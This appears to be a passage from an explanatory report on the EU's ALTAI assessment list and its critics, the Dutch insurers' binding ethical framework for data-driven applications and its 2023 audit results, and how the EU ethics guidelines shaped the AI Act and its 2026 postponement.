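Leaving out that whole section is harder to justify. Borg and colleagues themselves noted that driver assistance may contribute to self-driving vehicles, which could reduce accidents but put truck drivers out of work. They thought one supplier could not deal with such effects in isolation. That is reasonable, but the carmaker could say the same of itself, and then nobody would answer the questions.

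They concluded that SMIRK could be made "ALTAI-compliant", and that suitable safety and security certification would be enough. This was their own judgement, as ALTAI has no threshold for compliance. Their conclusion also suggests that in an industry with strict safety standards, much of the list duplicates work that engineers already have to do.

Borg and colleagues made three proposals for a revised ALTAI:

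- Separate versions for the concept, development and operation of a system, because the existing list often read as if the product were finished.
- Versions for particular industries, written by ethicists and engineers together, starting with examples from each field.
- A better structure. They wanted to split the long section on technical robustness, merge accountability questions that repeated earlier ones, and give every question its own number.

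The last proposal shows that the group had not removed all the overlap that it set out to remove after the pilot.

### Can a self-assessment produce a score?

Radclyffe and colleagues reviewed the tool without testing it on a particular system. They praised the expert group for moving from principles to procedures, asking a broad range of questions and giving organisations recommendations they could start with.

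Their main criticism was that ALTAI applies the same standard to everyone. A start-up trying out its first model may score badly next to a multinational, even if its safeguards suit its size. The tool also does not account for risk, although software that allocates seats on an aeroplane needs far less oversight than software that helps to fly it. And it leaves the initial assessment of fundamental rights out of the score, so a system could fail that assessment and still get a good diagram.

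They also considered it a strength that the group had turned its guidance into an "objective tool" with measurable results. But they pointed out that users cannot see how much each question contributes to the score, or what the tool does with written answers. A score based on an organisation's self-assessment and undisclosed weights is hardly objective, though it may still help a team compare its own system before and after changes.

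Radclyffe and colleagues wanted organisations to be able to compare their scores with those of their peers, as buyers can compare cars by their safety ratings. Those ratings work because independent testers crash the cars. If companies published self-assessed ALTAI scores, those that scored themselves most generously would rank highest, so outside checks would have to come before any ranking. Radclyffe and colleagues recognised this problem and wrote that independent audits would do more for trust.

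### ALTAI in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat ALTAI as a standard reference. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) places it among the earliest and most widely recognised frameworks for assessing trustworthy AI. It remains voluntary, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes.

*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports a typical recent use of ALTAI. It evaluates AgeX, a program that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. The lowest scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. The paper describes the program's environmental impact as negligible because AgeX relies on simple calculations and rule-based text. That may well be right, but it was AgeX's own developers who judged the low score harmless.

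*Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* applied the web tool to a voice assistant for industry, and the same two requirements scored lower than the rest. The tool gave no recommendations for either, although the team most needed advice there. Borg and colleagues had also found the worst fit in these two sections and in transparency. Perhaps narrow technical tools score lower because questions about social interaction or democracy hardly apply to them. Three cases are too few to be sure, and the undisclosed weights make it hard to check.

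Partners in SHAPES, a project that piloted technology for older people, were more positive about the tool. They found it reliable and easy to use, according to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*.

In health care, some authors have started to add the evidence that the self-assessment lacks. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* contains a table that matches the requirements to proof a developer could show. For human oversight, this includes training materials for clinicians and a way for them to overrule the system. For robustness, it includes reports from people who deliberately tried to make the system fail. An auditor can examine such material, whereas a "yes" in the web tool shows only what the developer believes.

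*TAI Scan Tool* (2025) presents a self-assessment tool that uses a language model to retrieve relevant documents and needs only minimal input from the user. This could save a small company a lot of time. But ALTAI is partly meant to get developers, lawyers and front-end staff to discuss a system together, and they may never do so if software completes most of the assessment.

General-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, are a harder case, as are agents, which use such models to carry out tasks over many steps. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* that the two need different forms of assessment. Evaluators can examine a language model's individual outputs, but with an agent they also have to follow the whole sequence of steps, or trajectory, because every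 step may look acceptable while the result is not. The researchers want measurements to include uncertainty estimates and traceable evidence, and they add a check on whether the evaluation itself is valid and reproducible.

ALTAI was designed for a system with a known purpose. One of its questions is whether the organisation has defined the risks "in each specific use-case", which the maker of a general-purpose model cannot do, because its customers keep finding new uses. The questions about a stop button, outside audits and telling people that they are dealing with AI still apply to agents, but an organisation could answer "yes" to each of them and still know little about what its agent will do over a hundred steps. ALTAI probably suits organisations that give a general-purpose model a particular job better than it suits the model's maker. An employer that uses one to rank CVs can answer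 most of the questions about hiring, but it depends on the maker for answers about the training data.

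## From guidelines to binding rules, 2020 to 2026

On 16 July 2020, according to its website, ALLAI announced a programme to help organisations apply the Guidelines and the ALTAI checklist, which the expert group presented the next day. The Guidelines are meant for every sector, so ALLAI offered to adapt them to a particular industry or organisation. It also offered to take organisations through ALTAI step by step, explaining the purpose of the questions and changing them where necessary. The programme also included a masterclass on how the expert group had worked and how it had derived the seven requirements from fundamental rights.

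According to ALLAI's *AI Policy*, the teachers were outside experts and members of ALLAI's board and advisory board, including four from the group that wrote the Guidelines. ALLAI has taught courses on this and other AI subjects at the Dutch tax authorities, two ministries, the consumer and market regulator, and the associations of Dutch banks and insurers. During the Covid pandemic, it also drew on the Guidelines to develop a framework for responsible AI in times of crisis.

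### A binding code for Dutch insurers

The Dutch Association of Insurers, which represents more than 95 per cent of the country's insurers, engaged ALLAI to turn the Guidelines into a code for its sector. Muller was already working on the code in autumn 2019, while she was a member of the expert group, according to *Catelijne Muller on AI and the Ethical Framework*, the association's interview from about 2022.

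ALLAI designed a method that took existing insurance codes and laws into account, and Muller explained it at a round table with insurers, policymakers and civil-society organisations. ALLAI then drafted the text, considering the insurers' comments, and the association's general assembly adopted it.

The Dutch Association of Insurers' *Ethical framework for data-driven applications by insurers* has 30 standards arranged under the EU guidelines' seven requirements. It has bound the association's members since 1 January 2021. It covers AI and any other data-driven decision-making that affects customers' trust, such as accepting customers, setting premiums, detecting fraud and handling claims. It also covers data and software that insurers buy from others. Members may not use a technique that conflicts with the framework, even if the law allows it.

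Customers can complain to Kifid, the Dutch complaints tribunal for financial services. A separate foundation audits the insurers, and the association is supposed to sanction those that do not comply. Neither the Guidelines nor ALTAI has anything comparable.

The standards are short and leave a lot to the insurer. Standard 1 requires an insurer to assess compliance before using an application, which includes making a conscious choice about its risks compared with those of traditional methods. This is close to Muller's human-in-command, because the insurer has to consider whether it wants the technology at all, though customers have no part in the decision. Under Standard 22, which is specific to insurance, insurers try to keep as many people as possible insurable and tell those who are hard to insure how they could reduce their risks. In the text above the standards, the guidelines' "societal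 and environmental well-being" has become "societal well-being", and none of the 30 standards concerns the environment.

The Dutch Association of Insurers also offers a toolkit from the consultancy KPMG, with questions for each standard. The association's *Responsible with data* warns that using the framework does not automatically make an application reliable or ethical.

### From unjust bias to a fraud check

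Standard 19 comes under the requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, specifically its sub-requirement to prevent unjust bias. If an insurer cannot avoid violations of fundamental rights, including "unjustified discriminatory bias", it will not deploy the application.

Software can fall under the ethical framework of the Verbond van Verzekeraars, the Dutch insurers' association, even when people make the final decision. The association's *Toelichting Ethisch Kader 2025* (2025) explains why, using the example of software that picks claims for an insurer's fraud investigators to check. If the software keeps picking claims from certain groups of the population, a careful human check afterwards cannot undo the skewed selection.

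The bias can also grow. If 50 of the 100 claims under investigation come from Amsterdam, the insurer will find a relatively large amount of fraud there. If it feeds those results back into the software, the next selection will contain even more people from Amsterdam.

Under standard 19, the insurer would have to look for such effects before using the software, and abandon the software if it found an unjustified bias it could not remove. Standard 21 requires the insurer to keep monitoring the effects on groups of customers afterwards. The association also suggests adding randomly chosen claims to the investigators' files, because an investigator who sees ten suspicious claims a day may come to assume that every customer is a fraudster.

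"Unjustified" is hard to apply here because insurers routinely treat people differently according to risk, and a postcode that predicts claims may also predict ethnicity. The association tells its members to watch the line between differentiation and discrimination closely, but standard 19 does not define that line.

### The audit of 2023

Stichting toetsing verzekeraars' *Ethisch Kader voor datagedreven toepassingen* (2023) covers the foundation's first audit. Of the association's 123 members, 86 asked for and received an exemption because they judged that they had no applications within the framework's scope. The foundation examined the other 37, which held 82 per cent of the market, according to the Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Verslag Verantwoording Zelfregulering* (2024).

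The auditors read each insurer's documents and spent a day interviewing its staff. They scored 28 of the 30 standards, leaving out those on data-protection law and complaints. An insurer scored 0 if it had not implemented a standard sufficiently, 1 if it had partly implemented it, and 2 if it had implemented it sufficiently. It failed the audit only if it scored 0 on a standard the foundation considered essential.

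| Result | Insurers (out of 37) |
|---|---|
| No zero on any standard | 12 |
| At least one zero, mostly on non-essential standards | 25 |
| A zero on an essential standard | 3 |
| Repaired this before a follow-up check | 2 |
| Full marks on every standard | 0 |

All three insurers that failed lacked a proper internal mechanism for controlling their AI systems and data sources. One of them declined a follow-up check and so did not comply with the framework. The association's 2024 audit report mentions no sanction against that insurer, though it does mention written warnings to insurers that had not acted on a different code.

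On standard 19, 25 insurers scored 2, five scored 1 and one scored 0. The standard did not apply to the other six, which had introduced no new application since January 2021. To score 2, an insurer had to routinely test its applications for harm to particular groups and show that it had done so for one of them. Throughout the audit, the auditors mainly checked whether controls existed, and only to a limited extent whether they worked. They did not test the software for bias themselves. A score of 2 is therefore good evidence that an insurer looks for discrimination, but much weaker evidence that its software does not discriminate.

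Accountability and transparency had the lowest scores. Twenty-five of the 37 insurers scored 0 on training for the staff who check data-driven systems. Eleven insurers mentioned the right to human intervention in their privacy statement but not when a customer applied for insurance online.

The auditors also noted that the framework did not require an insurer's board to consider whether a new application was ethically acceptable. Specialists made these decisions, and a board might not know that an application existed. This gap is surprising in a code drafted by Muller's organisation, because human-in-command begins with that decision.

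Despite these scores, Stichting toetsing verzekeraars would not judge whether the sector as a whole complied. Each insurer had decided for itself what counted as a data-driven application, and the auditors found that apparently similar software was in scope at one company and out of scope at another. They questioned companies that asked for an exemption, but the companies still largely made the choice themselves. The final pass rate of 97 per cent therefore covers only insurers that had accepted that the framework applied to them.

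### The 2025 revision

The association's revised framework took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers all AI systems under the AI Act, plus data-driven applications in core processes that directly or indirectly affect people such as private customers, the self-employed and employees, if customers' trust is at stake. Insurers must now keep a register of the applications the framework covers. The association merged some standards, including those on training, reducing the total to 28. It advises but does not require insurers to have a board member sign the assessment.

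The auditors had asked for concrete criteria and thresholds. The association supplied examples and a decision tree but deliberately left the scope open. It argued that it hardly matters to a customer whether a neural network or simple automation causes discrimination. That is a good reason for a broad scope, but it does not help insurers classify the same software consistently.

The next audit was due to run from December 2025 to March 2026. By January the association had moved the end date to June, according to the Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Verslag Verantwoording Zelfregulering* (2026). The foundation does not appear to have published the result yet, so it is unclear whether the revision has solved the problem of scope.

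Under the AI Act, AI that assesses risks or sets premiums for individuals in life and health insurance is high-risk and subject to stricter duties. Non-life insurance, such as car insurance, is not in that class, and Verbond van Verzekeraars believes that fraud detection isn't either. The association tells its members that, to keep these uses out of the high-risk class, the sector must show that it uses new technology to benefit customers and sets its own rules.

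This resembles the ethics washing Metzinger complained of. The insurers' framework is stronger than the voluntary texts he had in mind, because it is binding and the audit results are public, but the motive he suspected is documented in writing.

Hanzo van Beusekom, a board member of the AFM, which supervises Dutch financial markets, praised the framework in a speech to the association and warned that politicians might intervene if insurers did not limit personalised premiums themselves (*Speech van Hanzo van Beusekom*, 2026). He also asked whether the growing number of foreign insurers would follow the framework. The Verbond van Verzekeraars aims to apply it to every company active on the Dutch market (*Jaarplan 2026*). An association cannot bind non-members, so this would require their agreement or a law.

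### From the White Paper to the AI Act

While ALLAI worked with the insurers, the Commission was preparing legislation. It published a White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020, and two months later Metzinger and Coeckelbergh reviewed it in Tagesspiegel Background. They thought its strongest proposal was a compulsory assessment of high-risk AI before it goes on the market. They objected to simply dividing sectors into high-risk and low-risk, arguing that software moves from one use to another and that anything without the high-risk label could enter Europe unchecked. They also regretted the absence of any position on autonomous weapons and of the 720 professorships in AI ethics that the group had recommended.

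The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act partly met the objection about sectors. It defined high risk largely by what a system is for, such as ranking job applicants, and kept the assessment before sale. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission wrote that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the Guidelines.

The Act became law in 2024. Its first recital, in the copy from ICTRecht, includes the aim of promoting "human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Recital 27 lists the seven requirements, describes them as non-binding ethical principles, and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. The Act's duties are in its articles, which cover some of the seven requirements much more fully than others.

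| Requirement in the Guidelines | Main counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can oversee, override and stop a high-risk system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of the data behind high-risk systems; privacy is mostly left to data-protection law |
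| Transparency | Article 13: instructions for organisations that use high-risk systems; Article 50: telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No article of its own; checks for bias under Article 10 and, for some organisations, an assessment of fundamental rights under Article 27 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes under Article 95 |
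| Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17: documentation, logs and quality management for high-risk systems |

The CV-ranking program described earlier is a high-risk system. Its developer must examine the data for bias and design the program so that a recruiter can overrule it. The Guidelines had left the developer to weigh fairness against privacy when deciding whether to collect data on ethnicity. The 2024 text of Article 10 allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

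For most systems outside the high-risk class, the Guidelines are still voluntary. Article 95 encourages codes of conduct based on them, and the Dutch insurers already had one.

Parliament wanted more than this, and in June 2023 it proposed an Article 4a, under which everyone who develops or uses AI would make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles. These were nearly identical to the seven requirements but left out accountability. The final Act dropped the article. Sousa e Silva (2024) notes that the Act does not explicitly set out principles, although ideas such as fairness and transparency underlie its rules. Omitting the article probably mattered less than it seems, since under Parliament's own text the principles could be applied without creating new obligations.

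### What became of the red lines

The list that Metzinger and Bergmann drew up for the expert group had mixed success in the Act:

- **Citizen scoring:** Article 5 prohibits social scoring by public and private bodies if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to disadvantages in an unrelated context.
- **Facial recognition:** the police may not identify people remotely and in real time in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing persons or preventing a terrorist attack.
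- **AI that conceals what it is:** Article 50 requires disclosure, unless it is obvious that people are dealing with a machine.
- **Autonomous weapons:** the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Sousa e Silva considers the prohibited practices ill-defined and points out that they concern behaviour rather than types of AI system. So a police force or an insurer still has to decide whether its own plan is prohibited, though courts and regulators can now overrule that decision.

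### What Muller and ALLAI wanted from the Act

Muller was again the EESC's rapporteur when the committee responded to the Commission's proposal. The committee adopted her opinion in September 2021, a vote ALLAI reported in *EESC approves Catelijne Muller’s opinion on the AI Act with overwhelming majority*. The Commission had proposed to ban social scoring only by or for public authorities, and the committee wanted the ban to cover private organisations too. It also called for independent assessment of all high-risk AI, a way for people to complain and obtain redress, and the inclusion of requirements from the Guidelines that the proposal had neglected, such as fairness and environmental well-being.

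The final Act covers social scoring by private organisations and gives people a right to complain to the authorities. But developers of most high-risk systems, including hiring software, may still assess their own compliance. Parliament and others were making some of the same demands, so it is unclear from these results how much Muller's opinion contributed.

In the interview with the Dutch Association of Insurers, Muller welcomed the proposed law but called it enormously complicated. She advised insurers to worry more about the ban on social scoring than about the high-risk class, because they score people too. Her examples were an insurer that monitors how a customer drives and one that searches social media to check whether a customer who claims not to smoke is telling the truth. Under the final wording, a car premium based on driving looks fairly safe from the ban, because the data and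 the decision concern the same risk. An insurer would find it harder to defend a penalty based on unrelated behaviour.

She disagreed with the association's wish to stay out of the high-risk class. She argued that many insurance policies are essential to people and that common rules stop a careless competitor from gaining an advantage. She also thought many insurers had long met the requirements. The 2023 audit suggests this was optimistic, since 31 of the 37 insurers still needed to improve on at least one essential standard of their own, less detailed framework.

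ALLAI commented on successive drafts of the Act and then offered a compliance programme for it, as it had for the Guidelines. Organisations in that programme now have longer to prepare, because an amendment (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. Duties for uses such as hiring and life or health insurance now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, were due in August 2027 and now begin on 2 August 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*. The amendment also added a prohibition on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent.

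The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Muller and ALLAI do not seem to have taken a public position on the delay. Because of the delay, Dutch life and health insurers' own framework will have been in force for almost seven years before the Act's high-risk duties apply to them.
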